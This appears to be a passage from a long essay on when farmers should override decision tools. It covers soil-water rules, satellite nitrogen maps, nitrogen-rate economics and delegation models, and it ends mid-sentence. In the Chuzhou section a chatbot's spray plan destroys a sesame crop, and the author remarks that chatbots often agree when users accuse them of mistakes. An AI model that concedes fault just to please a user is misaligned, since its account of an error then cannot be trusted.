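The most useful idea in FARMSCAPE turned out to be the researchers' metaphor of soil as a leaky bucket. Rain fills the bucket, and crops, evaporation and drainage empty it. At first, enthusiastic farmers bought ovens and scales to dry and weigh soil samples so that they could tell how full the bucket was. *Farmers use intuition to reinvent analytic decision support* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2012) reports that when the researchers interviewed the farmers again about ten years later, almost nobody was measuring soil water. They were instead using various intuitive estimates, which they had calibrated against the bucket.

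McCown, Hochman and Carberry quote a farmer who had 30 centimetres of moist soil while the neighbours were already spreading fertiliser and ploughing. The farmer refused to plant sorghum until the moisture reached at least 60 or 70 centimetres, and wanted more for cotton. The farmer no longer had access to the model, but was confident because the threshold had "been calculated".

Such a rule works because depth is a good stand-in for water on a familiar soil. If moist soil holds $k$ millimetres of usable water per centimetre of depth, then soil that is moist to a depth of $d$ centimetres holds

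$$W = kd.$$

Suppose the farmer's clay holds 1.8 millimetres of water per centimetre of depth. Moist soil 30 centimetres deep then contains 54 millimetres of water, and 65 centimetres contains 117. The farmer can find the depth in a few minutes by pushing a rod into the ground until it stops. But if the farmer rents a sandier paddock that holds only 1 millimetre per centimetre, 65 centimetres of moist soil contains only 65 millimetres, little more than the 54 that was too little to plant on at home. A farmer who remembers that the depth was a way to estimate stored water would know to check how much the new soil can hold, but one who remembers only the 65 centimetres would plant.

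The researchers had expected farmers to consult the model for each season's decisions, but farmers mostly used it as a kind of game to work out rules, and then needed it much less. They still wanted simulations when they had a new plan to try. Ingram mentions a similar observation by Long and Parton that users stopped once they had "learnt the principles". Measuring a tool's success by its number of current users would therefore treat people who stopped for this reason as failures.

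McCown, Carberry and colleagues conclude that the farmers' shortcuts kept their decisions accurate. However, they judged the programme by what farmers and advisers said about it and by how well it fitted theories of judgement, neither of which measures yields. Farmers' estimates can also become less accurate once nobody checks them. A simple test would be to record farmers' estimates of the soil water in a few paddocks each year, then compare them with soil cores. Farmers whose estimates were still close could carry on without the instruments, and the others would know they needed to recalibrate.

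Overrides are harder to interpret when farmers have learned from the tool itself. A farmer who rejects a recommendation to plant may be relying on a rule that came from an earlier version of the same model. The farmer's opinion then adds little independent information, though it can still be right if the new version lacks a recent measurement from the paddock.

### Swedish farmers and the satellite map

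CropSAT, a free Swedish tool, leaves part of the calculation to the farmer. It uses satellite images to map the amount of green growth across a field and divides the range into five classes. The farmer enters a nitrogen rate for each class, and the tool produces a file that sets how much the spreader applies in each part of the field. For *Considering farmers' situated knowledge of using agricultural decision support systems*, Lundström and Lindblom (2018) watched farmers and advisers use CropSAT on winter wheat.

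An experienced farmer recognised most of what the map showed and could have drawn it himself. He said one field was poorer at the far end because the soil was lighter and had probably received less manure over the years, being a long way from the old farmhouse. In another field, which he had farmed for 30 years, he pointed out the gravel ridge, the hollow and the heavy clay. He also corrected the image in one place, where the wheat was not as good as it looked on the screen. The soil there was still cold, so he expected the wheat to improve.

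Another farmer and his adviser disagreed about why a patch of wheat was thin. The adviser thought salt from the road had damaged the clay and left the soil compacted. The farmer said they had stored straw bales there and a truck had come to collect them, and the adviser accepted this at once. The satellite could detect the thin growth but not its cause. The cause affects how much nitrogen to apply, since extra nitrogen may rescue wheat that is short of it but will mostly go to waste where the roots can't get through packed soil. A formula that always gave more to thin patches, or always gave less, would be wrong in one of these cases.

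Explaining the map was easier than choosing the rates. A younger farmer planned to spread an average of 80 kilograms per hectare but had to phone his adviser to ask how much to vary it. The experienced farmer and his business partner struggled to compare a CropSAT image with a map from their tractor's nitrogen sensor, even though they had used such sensors for years. They believed that they could sometimes judge the crop better than the sensor. They may have been right, but they had no detailed results to check this against, so their belief deserves no more weight than bail judges' confidence in their own decisions.

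Farmers and advisers also used CropSAT in a way its developers had not intended. The tractor sensor needs calibrating on a representative part of the field, and one adviser used the satellite image to choose where to drive. The image's main strength is that it shows the whole field at once, which helps with this choice.

The study covered only a few farmers on four occasions. Lundström and Lindblom could not confirm that the farmers carried out the decisions they discussed, and they did not compare yields. The study gives good evidence of what farmers can add to a satellite map, but only weak evidence about whether their corrections helped. Lundström (2022) reaches a similar view of milking robots in her thesis, *Care in digital farming*. She argues that dairy farmers need a practised eye for their cows at least as much after the robots arrive, because they have to interpret the robots' data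 as well as watch the animals.

### Good and poor reasons for rejecting a tool

Farmers have good reason not to use a tool if they have already learned its rule, or if entering the data would take more time than the advice is worth. General distrust of software is a weaker reason. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that distrust in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the available human judgement.

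They surveyed 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024 about spraying wheat against fungus. Each farmer said how much they would pay for a recommendation from a human adviser and for one from an AI tool. The survey said how often each had improved the economic result in the past, which was 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time, and that the two were otherwise the same. Farmers made this choice three times with different figures, and also answered questions about how anxious AI made them. In simplified form, the model is

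$$\Delta\text{WTP} = a + b\,\Delta P + \beta A,$$

where $\Delta\text{WTP}$ is the extra amount a farmer would pay for the AI's advice, $\Delta P$ is how much better the AI has performed, and $A$ is the farmer's anxiety about AI. Massfeller and colleagues treat a negative $\beta$ as algorithm aversion, because it means that anxious farmers pay less for the AI at the same level of performance.

The preliminary estimate of $\beta$ was −0.35, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.40 to −0.31. Anxious farmers preferred the human even when the AI had done better. Anxiety was also associated with a weaker intention to use such tools, though that estimate was much less precise. The choice involved no particular field, so the farmers could not have been drawing on private information about one. This is fairly good evidence that some farmers would reject a tool for reasons unrelated to its advice.

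Some of that reluctance could still be sensible. The survey gave farmers each adviser's success rate, but not how bad the mistakes were. Suppose good advice gains €30 per hectare. Following a human who is right 90 per cent of the time and loses €40 per hectare when wrong would gain an average of €23. Following an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time but loses €200 when wrong would gain €18.50. Nothing in the survey suggested that the AI's mistakes were worse, but farmers with bad experiences of farm software might assume so, and most of these farmers' experiences had been rather bad. They may also have doubted that an average success rate would hold on their own land. The choices were also hypothetical, so farmers might be more or less reluctant with real money at stake.

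Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues asked more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America to choose between hypothetical AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial detail, the data they required and who owned those data. The researchers could infer from these choices how much the advisers valued each feature. According to a University of Vermont press release, the advisers cared most about cost and about keeping at least shared control of the data. They preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over extremely accurate tools that required a lot of data collection on the farm. They also wanted to be able to adjust a tool to local conditions and edit its recommendations, and they did not want it to replace them.

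The preference for simpler tools makes sense for an adviser with many clients. If a more accurate tool took two extra hours per farm, an adviser with 80 farms would need about a month of extra work. But advisers' wish to edit recommendations doesn't show that their edits would improve them. Demand planners also liked to adjust forecasts, and many of their small changes made the forecasts worse. Advisers also have a financial interest in not being replaced, so their preferences are better evidence of which tools they will use than of who should make the decision.

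### Chatbots and the sesame crop in Chuzhou

Chatbots avoid much of the inconvenience that put farmers off earlier software. A farmer can ask about any problem in ordinary language, whenever it comes up, without learning a new program. But farmers may then follow advice they have no way of judging.

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in China's Anhui province, lost about 10 hectares of sesame after following a chatbot's advice. Lizhi News reporters interviewed him and read his chat history for a story that 凤凰网 republished as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). Wu had used the chatbot for more than a year to decide when to spray and fertilise. He doubted it at first, but its answers seemed thorough, and he gradually came to follow it completely.

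On 10 July the chatbot gave Wu a full plan for spraying his sesame from the air against weeds and insects. It included two insecticides and two weedkillers: haloxyfop-P, which kills grasses, and fomesafen, which kills broad-leaved plants such as sesame. Wu said the crop was failing by the next day and died faster than the weeds. When he challenged the chatbot, its reply attributed the loss to the fomesafen. Local pesticide dealers told the reporters that fomesafen was a soybean weedkiller and unsuitable for sesame fields. An agricultural technician said farmers could use it around some other crops, but only if they aimed it at the weeds instead of spraying the whole field.

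百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), another Chinese report, identifies the app as Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. A customer-service worker told Lizhi News that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. The Argentine newspaper Diario UNO notes that no independent investigation has confirmed that fomesafen alone destroyed the crop, and that the reported loss of 150,000 yuan, about $21,000, is Wu's own estimate. The chatbot's admission is weak evidence, since chatbots often agree when a user accuses them of a mistake. The explanation from the dealers and the technician is better evidence, and it fits what the chemical does.

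This mistake had nothing to do with local knowledge. The chatbot did not need to know anything about Wu's soil or weather, because fomesafen sprayed over the top would damage sesame in almost any field. A dealer, a product label or the province's free advice line could have prevented it. Wu's long experience with the app misled him because it was mostly with other kinds of question. Even a perfect record on the same kind of question would have been less reassuring than it seems. If a source gives $n$ independent answers without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about

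$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 good answers, that is 3 in 100.

The app displayed small print at the top of the conversation warning that AI output might be wrong and should be checked. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that one explicit warning with the plan would have stopped him. He may be right, but a notice that appears above every conversation doesn't help a farmer identify which answer to doubt.

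The Chuzhou case doesn't show how often chatbots give farmers bad advice, because farmers whose crops survive don't make the news. Some published tests of chatbots on farming questions used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are years out of date, so they don't show how often the models farmers use now give bad advice. Newer models probably make fewer general mistakes like the one in Chuzhou. But even a model with perfect agronomic knowledge couldn't take into account that the north-east corner of a maize field floods in most springs unless the grower mentioned it, either unprompted or in reply to a question. Agronomists have to ask about such things too, but they can also walk the field. The Anhui advice line told reporters that local technicians could visit farms to inspect the seedlings and soil.

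Wu could also have tested the plan on a small area first. By his own estimate of the loss, the sesame was worth about 15,000 yuan per hectare, so spraying a tenth of a hectare would have risked about 1,500 yuan, and he would have seen the result the next day. A trial strip is less helpful for choosing a nitrogen rate, because the grower has to wait until harvest for the result, and the best rate may be different the following year.

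## Farmers' fertiliser rates compared with recommended rates

Nobody knows in spring which nitrogen rate will be most profitable on a maize field, but researchers can estimate it after harvest if they applied several rates in side-by-side strips. The strips show what the rejected rates would have yielded, so selective outcomes are much less of a problem than in courts or hospitals. Most of these trials come from the American Midwest, where farmers measure in pounds per acre. One pound per acre is about 1.12 kilograms per hectare, so the 180 kilograms per hectare recommended for the field with the flooding corner is about 160 pounds per acre.

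### Deriving the economically optimal rate

The first pounds of nitrogen raise the yield a lot, later ones add less, and eventually the yield stops rising. Suppose that $N$ pounds per acre give a yield, in bushels per acre, of

$$Y(N) = 80 + 1.3N - 0.003N^2$$

up to about 217 pounds, and that anything beyond this makes no difference. If a bushel sells for $p$ and a pound of nitrogen costs $w$, the farmer earns $pY(N) - wN$ before other costs. Another pound is worth spreading as long as the extra grain sells for more than the pound costs. Profit therefore peaks where

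$$pY'(N) = w, \quad\text{which gives}\quad N^* = \frac{1.3 - w/p}{0.006}.$$

The economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR) is the rate at which the last pound of nitrogen adds grain worth what that pound cost. With maize at \$4 a bushel and nitrogen at 40 cents a pound, the EONR is 200 pounds. At that rate, the last pound adds a tenth of a bushel, worth 40 cents.

The EONR changes with prices. In spring 2026, when the conflict in Iran had raised fertiliser prices, Farm and Dairy's *Do you need to reevaluate the nitrogen strategy on your farm?* (2026) put Ohio prices at \$4.40 for maize and 92 cents for a pound of nitrogen in urea. At those prices, the EONR for the same field would be about 182 pounds.

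Small mistakes cost little, because the profit curve is nearly flat at its peak. At the original prices, the field would give these results:

| Rate (lb per acre) | Yield (bushels per acre) | Profit lost (\$ per acre) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 203 | 43 |
| 170 | 214 | 11 |
| 200 | 220 | 0 |
| 230 | 221 | 9 |
| 260 | 221 | 21 |

Being 60 pounds short costs about twice as much as being 60 pounds over.

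### How the MRTN tool averages trials

The Maximum Return to Nitrogen (MRTN) tool is a free online calculator that Midwestern universities introduced in the mid-2000s. Gong, Mieno and Bullock (2022), in *Using On-farm Precision Experimentation Data to Analyse Maximum Return to Nitrogen (MRTN) Recommendations*, describe how it works. Researchers fit a yield curve to each past trial in a region and calculate the return to nitrogen at every rate:

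$$R_i(N) = p\left[Y_i(N) - Y_i(0)\right] - wN.$$

They then average these returns over all the region's trials, and the tool recommends the rate at which the average is highest.

The MRTN rate is usually not the average of the trials' EONRs. Suppose a region has two fields with yield curves of the shape above, but the soil in one supplies 60 pounds more nitrogen than before and the soil in the other 60 pounds less. Their EONRs are 140 and 260 pounds, which average 200. The MRTN rate is higher, about 243, because spreading too little costs more than spreading too much by the same amount. At 243 pounds the first field loses \$38 per acre and the second \$3, while at 200 they would lose \$21 and \$43.

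A user enters only a location, the previous crop and the two prices. Two fields in the same region with the same previous crop and prices therefore get the same rate, even if one is sand and the other clay, or one has just had a week of standing water. The averaging also discards differences between years, so the tool gives a good long-run rate for a typical field rather than a forecast for a particular field in a particular season. It also gives a range of rates that earn within \$1 per acre of the peak. The \$1 describes the average curve and was never a limit on the loss in any one field, although Gong and colleagues call the tool riskier than its developers claimed because single fields often lost far more than \$1.

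Old trials can also make the average out of date. Iowa State University researchers found that the most profitable rate had risen by about 1.2 per cent a year for thirty years, as reported in Roepke (2025), *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades*. Prairie Rivers of Iowa, a conservation group, found that the old calculator's 140 pounds for maize after soybeans would have been at least 10 pounds below the EONR in 62 per cent of recent trials from seven Iowa sites.

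### Thirty-one tools and the farmer's usual rate

Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance*, compared 31 ways of choosing a nitrogen rate at 49 sites in eight states between 2014 and 2016. The 31 include the farmer's usual rate, and count a method twice if it was tested both for applying all the nitrogen at planting and for splitting it between planting and early summer. At each site they applied eight rates, from 0 to 315 kilograms per hectare, and estimated the economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR) from the yields. The EONR estimates spanned that whole range.

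Only 10 of the 31 recommendation methods gave higher rates where the economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR) was higher. The best of them, a soil nitrate test in late spring, explained 20 per cent of the variation in EONR. The old rule of 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel of expected yield recommended more where the crop tended to need less. The table gives results for split applications, in kilograms per hectare.

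| Method | Average difference from EONR | Typical error | Sites within 30 kg of EONR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's usual rate | +31 | 84 | 29% |
| MRTN | +19 | 72 | 42% |
| Early-summer soil nitrate test | −4 | 70 | 43% |
| Leaf-colour sensor | −7 | 83 | 44% |
| Rule based on expected yield | +65 | 113 | 18% |
| Crop simulation (Maize-N) | −48 | 122 | 14% |

The farmers' usual rates did somewhat worse than the better tools but much better than the worst ones. Even the better tools missed by more than 30 kilograms at most sites. Ransom and colleagues could test MRTN at only 36 sites because Missouri and Nebraska had no suitable database. Its lead over the farmers may therefore partly reflect easier fields. All the methods except the simulation earned similar profits, with no statistically clear difference.

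These results don't measure the value of overrides. About half of the sites were on research stations, where the "farmer's rate" came from the station manager. It was also the rate that person normally used in good conditions, so it left out any adjustment for a wet spring or a late planting. If farmers' local knowledge lies in such adjustments, the study could not have detected it.

### Where growers' own rates earned more

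Gong and colleagues ran 42 trials on twelve farms in Illinois and Ohio from 2016 to 2021, using GPS-guided machinery to vary the fertiliser rate across whole fields. They could compare the MRTN rate with the grower's in 38 trials. In the other four, the MRTN rate fell outside the tested range.

According to the paper's text, growers' rates earned more in 23 of the 42 trials, but its table shows 22 of 38. Two of those 22 rest on growers' rates of 757 and 863 pounds per acre, which must be errors. The gains listed for these two trials are even larger than the gap in earnings between the MRTN rate and the best possible rate. Without them, growers' rates earned more in 20 of 36 trials.

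Although the growers' rates earned more than the MRTN rates in a majority of the 36 trials, they earned about 50 cents per acre less on average, a negligible difference. Several of the growers' gains were less than a dollar, and a few large gains and losses determined the average. On one southern Illinois field in 2018, the grower spread 180 pounds against an MRTN rate of 217 and an estimated EONR of 179, and earned \$54 more per acre. On another in 2017, the grower spread 160 pounds where MRTN recommended 200 and the crop needed about 237, and earned \$84 less.

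Both the farmers' rates and the recommended rates had a lot of room for improvement. In the 38 trials, the recommended Maximum Return to Nitrogen (MRTN) rates earned on average about \$17 per acre less than the estimated economically optimal nitrogen rates (EONRs). The EONR was above MRTN's profitable range in 23 trials and below it in 8, so raising or lowering every recommendation by the same amount would not have corrected the mismatch.

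A regional average can miss differences between nearby fields. In 2021, the maximum return to nitrogen (MRTN) rate was 192 pounds per acre for two Ohio fields a mile apart, but their estimated economically optimum nitrogen rates (EONRs) were 151 and 210. The grower's rates were generally higher on the field that needed less nitrogen, at 172 to 197 pounds, than on the field that needed more, at 156 to 180. Those ranges came from commercial prescription maps, so the mistake may not have been the grower's own.

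The EONRs are uncertain. For one northern Illinois field in 2020, two statistical models gave an EONR of about 129 pounds, and two others gave 218 and 237. The Ohio field's EONR of 151 pounds was at the low end of the tested rates, so the true EONR may have been lower. Any method will also look worse when researchers compare it with the peak of a curve they fitted after harvest, since part of that peak may be noise.

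### The season that farmers and tools could not foresee

The largest set of trials comes from the Iowa Nitrogen Initiative, which Iowa State University runs with the state government and farm businesses. In *How Close Are Farmer-Applied Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates To The Economic Optimum?*, Baum and Archontoulis compared farmers' rates with the economic optimum nitrogen rate (EONR) in 755 trials from 2023 to 2025. About a third of the fields got too little nitrogen.

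They report average differences of 20, 2 and 39 pounds "between the EONR and farmer-applied rates", but do not state which they subtracted from which. The positive 39 for 2025 must mean that farmers spread more than the EONR on average, because 83 per cent of fields had more than enough that year. Adding the differences to the yearly EONRs in Iowa Corn's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026) gives the farmers' average rates.

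| Year | Average EONR (lb per acre) | Farmers' average rate (lb per acre) | Fields with too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 196 | 216 | 41% |
| 2024 | 226 | 228 | 47% |
| 2025 | 171 | 210 | 17% |

Between 2024 and 2025 the economically optimum nitrogen rate (EONR) fell by 55 pounds, but farmers cut their average rate by only 18. From late June through July 2025, microbes in the warm, wet soil released a near-record amount of nitrogen from organic matter, so the crop needed less fertiliser. In that year's trials, farmers had applied 44 per cent of the nitrogen the previous autumn and 13 per cent in spring before planting, so most of it was already in the ground by then.

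MRTN could not have predicted the release either, since it does not account for the season's weather. A soil test in early June would have measured the nitrate present by then, but not what the soil released in July. Iowa's newer tool, N-FACT, lets users choose an expected type of weather, which helps only if they choose correctly. Much of the gap between a farmer's rate and the EONR is therefore unrelated to how well the farmer knows the field. To judge whether the farmer's rate or the tool's was better, researchers should compare the profits from both rates in the same trials, because the EONR uses information that was available to neither.

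Farmers who cut their own rates had similarly mixed results. Practical Farmers of Iowa, a farmers' network, organises trials in which members with healthy soils compare their usual rate with a lower one in randomised strips. Practical Farmers of Iowa (2025) found that the lower rate potentially saved money in 7 of 22 trials in 2024, a wet year. In 2025 it did so in 19 of 27, according to NCAT's *Farmer Nitrogen-Reduction Experiments Yield Results* (2026). If a farmer had tried a lower rate in only one of these years, the year would probably have determined whether the usual rate seemed wasteful or about right.

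### Sensors in Missouri and phone advice in Nigeria

A farmer who waits until early summer can let the crop reveal part of what the soil has supplied. Sensors on the spreader measure the light reflected by the leaves and compare it with the reading from well-fed maize. In the version that Ransom and colleagues tested, the amount to add is

$$N_{\text{add}} = (N_{\text{usual}} - N_{\text{applied}})\sqrt{\frac{1-S}{0.3}},$$

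where $S$ is the crop's reading divided by that of well-fed maize. Suppose a farmer usually spreads 200 kilograms per hectare and has already applied 45. If $S$ is 0.925, the formula adds half of the remaining 155 kilograms, or about 78.

The formula starts from the farmer's usual rate and adjusts it using the sensor, so it builds on the farmer's judgement instead of replacing it. The adjusted rate came within 30 kilograms of the EONR at 44 per cent of sites, compared with 29 per cent for the usual rate alone. But its typical error was hardly smaller than the usual rate's, because it did badly where the crop needed little or no extra nitrogen.

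In 55 trials on Missouri farms between 2004 and 2008, Peter Scharf and colleagues put sensors on farmers' own equipment and compared the resulting nitrogen rates with those the farmers chose. The results, published in 2011, showed that the sensor rates used about 14 pounds less nitrogen per acre and earned about \$17 more per acre, without reducing yields. Because these farmers were choosing real rates for their own fields, this is stronger evidence against leaving the rate entirely to the farmer than the comparison of 31 tools. However, it comes from one state and reflects the prices and equipment of that time.

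Many smallholders in Africa spread too little fertiliser, and a recommendation may be the first they have had for their own plot. In a three-year randomised trial published in 2022, Oyakhilomen Oyinbo and colleagues gave some maize farmers in northern Nigeria site-specific advice from a digital tool, gave others the same advice with information about how much maize prices vary, and gave a control group neither. The advice improved how farmers applied fertiliser and raised their yields, but didn't necessarily lead them to use more. Farmers who also learned about price risk invested more in fertiliser and kept doing so after the first year, though the gains in investment and income were small.

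Because the Nigerian farmers were free to ignore the advice, the trial measured the benefit of offering it, not whether farmers were right to depart from it. Their response to the price information suggests that some had held back on fertiliser because a yield forecast gave them too little information about what they might earn. A tool that recommended a higher rate without addressing that financial risk would have left out something the farmers cared about.

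### Extra nitrogen as insurance

Ransom and colleagues note that nitrogen is cheap compared with the grain it can add, so the easiest way for farmers to deal with uncertainty is to apply too much. This can be sensible even for a farmer who cares only about average profit. If the EONRs of 140 and 260 pounds came from two equally likely seasons on one field, instead of from two fields, the best single rate would again be 243 pounds. After harvest, that rate would look 103 pounds too high in half of the seasons and 17 pounds too low in the rest, but it would still earn about \$11 per acre a year more than 200 pounds would.

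Iowa farmers' rates fit this pattern, exceeding the EONR by an average of about 20 pounds per acre over the three years, although a third of the fields were under-fertilised. Baum and Archontoulis see no consistent evidence of over-fertilisation in these figures. However, the farmers volunteered for the trials, and volunteers may manage nitrogen more carefully than other farmers.

Insurance is a weaker reason for exceeding the MRTN rate, because the tool's averaging already allows for the higher cost of applying too little. A farmer who adds a safety margin is mostly paying for the same protection twice. Gong and colleagues cite a study by Sellars and others in which 70 per cent of Illinois maize fields received more nitrogen than MRTN's profitable range. Some of those fields may have needed more than the regional average. Some farmers may have had debts that made one bad harvest unusually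 dangerous, and others may have overestimated how much nitrogen raises yields. Agricultural Policy Review's *The Yield Response to Nitrogen* reports that farmers' beliefs about this effect can be badly biased.

One way to separate these reasons is to offer farmers a payment if yields drop, as an alternative to spreading extra fertiliser for insurance. Iowa Public Radio's *Farmers put soil health to the test with multi-state fertilizer reduction study* (2026) describes such a scheme, also run by Practical Farmers of Iowa. An agronomist suggests a rate for the field, and the farmer receives \$5 per acre for enrolling, or \$30 if the yield drops. Farmers who spread extra only as protection should be willing to accept a lower rate on those terms. Those who refuse may doubt that \$30 would cover the loss, or may know something about the field that the agronomist doesn't.

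### Private profit and water pollution

The EONR is based only on what the farmer pays and earns. It leaves out the harm to other people when rain washes some of the unused nitrogen into streams and wells. According to the newsletter agdatanews, nitrate exceeds the federal drinking-water limit in more than 20 per cent of shallow household wells in American farming areas, and nutrients from the Mississippi basin have left about 5,000 square miles of the Gulf of Mexico too low in oxygen for much marine life.

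If each extra pound of nitrogen does $e$ dollars of damage to others, the best rate for everyone together satisfies

$$pY'(N) = w + e.$$

Ransom and colleagues valued lost nitrate at \$2.75 per kilogram, roughly the cost of keeping it out of the water with measures such as cover crops. If 40 per cent of each extra pound escapes, $e$ is about 50 cents, and the best rate in the original example drops from 200 pounds to 179. This cut would cost the farmer about \$5 per acre and benefit other people by about \$10.

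The gain would be smaller on fields that lose little nitrogen. The study covered in Roepke's article also estimated a lower rate intended to limit pollution. *Ideal nitrogen fertilizer rates in Corn Belt have been climbing for decades* (2025), a press release about the same research, reports that moving to that rate would reduce yields by about 6 per cent but nitrogen losses only slightly. Sotirios Archontoulis, one of the researchers, considers that a bad trade. Much of the nitrate comes from the soil's own organic matter, and cutting fertiliser does little to reduce that source in the short run.

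A better profit-maximising tool can't settle this conflict and may even increase pollution. Jordan (2023) reported in *Iowa State, partners do farm trials to update nitrogen fertilizer recommendations* that when the trials began, critics expected the revised calculator to recommend more fertiliser. If the EONR has been rising, an accurate update would recommend more. Carrie Laboski, who helped develop MRTN, told The Gazette that it was "predicated on being profitable for farms".

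Farmers can sometimes cut their nitrogen rate substantially and lose almost no profit. Farm and Dairy reported that at Ohio's spring 2026 prices for anhydrous ammonia, a cheaper fertiliser than urea, applying 200 pounds of nitrogen per acre would earn about as much as applying 130. Many farmers in the area were applying more than 200.

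## Deciding who has the last word

A farm company that hires managers has to decide whether they may set their own nitrogen rates or must use the recommended ones. Economists who study delegation treat this as a choice between two imperfect decision-makers. Head office lacks some local facts, while the manager has those facts but makes mistakes and may have slightly different goals from head office. Head office should let the manager decide when its lack of local facts would do more harm than the manager's mistakes and differing goals.

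### A rule for delegating

Let $y$ be the most profitable rate for a field, $m$ the recommended rate and $h$ the manager's rate. Suppose that the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. The manager's rate is wrong by $b$ on average (the bias), and the error varies around that average with standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The recommendation is right on average, but the best rate varies around it with standard deviation $\sigma_y$, because fields differ in ways the system doesn't record. The average squared errors are $b^2+\sigma_h^2$ for the manager and $\sigma_y^2$ for the recommendation, so the company should defer to the manager when

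$$b^2+\sigma_h^2 < \sigma_y^2.$$

Suppose the manager spreads 20 pounds per acre too much on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the best rate varies around the recommendation with a standard deviation of 30. The manager's mean squared error is 20² + 15² = 625 and the recommendation's is 30² = 900, so the manager should decide. If a new version of the software reduces the recommendation's standard deviation to 20, its mean squared error falls to 400 and the recommendation should stand, even though the manager is as accurate as before.

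On the example field used to derive the EONR, with maize at \$4 a bushel, an error of $x$ pounds costs roughly 1.2 cents times $x^2$ per acre. The manager's errors would cost an average of about \$7.50 per acre, the old recommendation's \$10.80 and the new one's \$4.80. Differences this small are hard to measure. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the company would need strip trials on about 110 fields before the gap between the manager's mean squared error of 625 and the old recommendation's 900 reached twice its standard error.

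The rule assumes that spreading too much is as harmful as spreading too little, so it overstates the damage done by a manager who errs on the high side. It also assumes that the recommendation is right on average. If the new version were 15 pounds too low on this company's land, its score would rise from 400 to 625, the same as the manager's. The rule also requires that both scores come from the same kinds of field and that the manager take as much care after getting the last word as before.

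### When a blend beats both

The company could also spread a weighted average of the two rates, $wh+(1-w)m$. Write $A$ for the recommendation's average squared error and $B$ for the manager's. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weight on the manager's rate and the resulting average squared error are

$$w=\frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad \frac{AB}{A+B}.$$

With the old software, the best weight on the manager's judgment is 0.59, and the error falls to 369, well below the manager's 625 and the software's 900. With the new software, the weight drops to 0.39 and the error to 244. So ignoring the manager altogether may be a waste even when the software's recommendation should be more accurate than the manager's judgment.

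Correcting the bias can help even more. If the company knows that the manager always sets the rate about 20 pounds too high, it can subtract 20, which leaves an average squared error of 225. The manager's corrected rate is then more accurate than even the new recommendation. The correction works only while the bias stays the same, and a manager who finds out about it may start adding 40 pounds instead of 20.

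A blend does little good when the two make the same mistakes. Let $C$ be the average product of their errors. A blend can beat both only if $C$ is smaller than both $A$ and $B$. If $A$ is 900, $B$ is 625 and $C$ is 600, the best blend scores 623, which is too small an improvement on 625 to be worth the trouble. A manager who learned a rule of thumb from an earlier version of the software might make many of the same mistakes as the current one.

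Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, describe gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented. But many decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, don't allow an average. Averaging also handles broken-leg cues badly. If the north-east corner is under water and the grower wants to spread nothing there, a blend with a weight of 0.59 would still put 74 kilograms per hectare on the flooded maize.

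### Choosing case by case

Neither party has to decide every case. Suppose that the averages of 900 and 625 hide these differences between fields:

| Kind of field | Share of fields | Recommendation's squared error | Manager's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well drained | 70% | 400 | 550 |
| Often floods | 20% | 2,900 | 450 |
| Newly rented | 10% | 400 | 1,500 |
| All | 100% | 900 | 625 |

If the manager decides only on the fields that often flood, the average squared error falls to 410.

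Learning-to-defer methods find such divisions from data. Developers train a model $f$ together with a rule $r$ that sends some cases to a person. For recorded facts $x$, $r(x)$ is 1 if the person decides and 0 if the model does. The aim is to minimise

$$E\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y)+r(x)\,(\ell(h,y)+c)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong decision and $c$ is the cost of the person's time. The best rule hands over a case when the person's expected loss plus $c$ is lower than the model's expected loss.

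Training both parts together matters because the model needs to be good only at the cases it handles. If managers handle the flood-prone fields, for example, developers can fit the model to dry ones. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite a 2025 paper by Greenwood and colleagues showing that an AI chosen for this shared role can do better than the AI that would be best on its own. They also cite work by Tan and colleagues that derives a rule for when to call in a person under a fixed budget for human review and applies it to peer review.

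To train such a system, developers need past cases that include the recorded facts, the person's own decision and enough outcome data to judge both options. Strip trials supply all of this for nitrogen decisions, but bail records show how defendants behave on release only when a judge released them.

The division can also go out of date when staff change. A rule trained on one manager's decisions may send flood-prone fields to a successor who has never seen them flood. People may do worse if they receive only hard cases all day, and they may lose their skill at the cases they no longer see. The company would also stop collecting evidence about how well they handle those cases. One remedy is to keep asking for the person's judgement on a small random sample of the cases the model decides.

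A more basic limit is that the rule uses only recorded facts. It can send a flood-prone field to the manager only if somebody has recorded that the field floods, so it would miss a well-drained field where a drain collapsed last night. A system that assigns cases automatically therefore still needs a way for practitioners to claim a case.

### Discretion for people with good records

A company could apply the delegation rule to each manager separately and let those with good records override the recommendation. The bail study found lasting differences between judges, so records can be informative, but short ones are easy to misread. Suppose one manager's average squared error over ten trials is 300, compared with 625 for all managers and 400 for the new recommendation. If ten trials justify keeping only a quarter of the difference from the group average, as in the example of the emergency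 doctors, the best estimate of this manager's error is 544, and the recommendation should still stand.

Managers who must follow the recommendation can't build a record from their results. The company can solve this by asking them to write down the rate they would have chosen and testing it in a few strips. It should choose the fields itself, because managers who wanted discretion might test only their safest ideas, and the company would learn little about the risky decisions where their knowledge could be most valuable.

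### A limited number of overrides

Another possibility is to let people override a fixed number of times. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use $K$ overrides over $T$ periods. In each period the person learns how much an override would gain, and either spends one or saves it. The best policy is to override when the gain is at least
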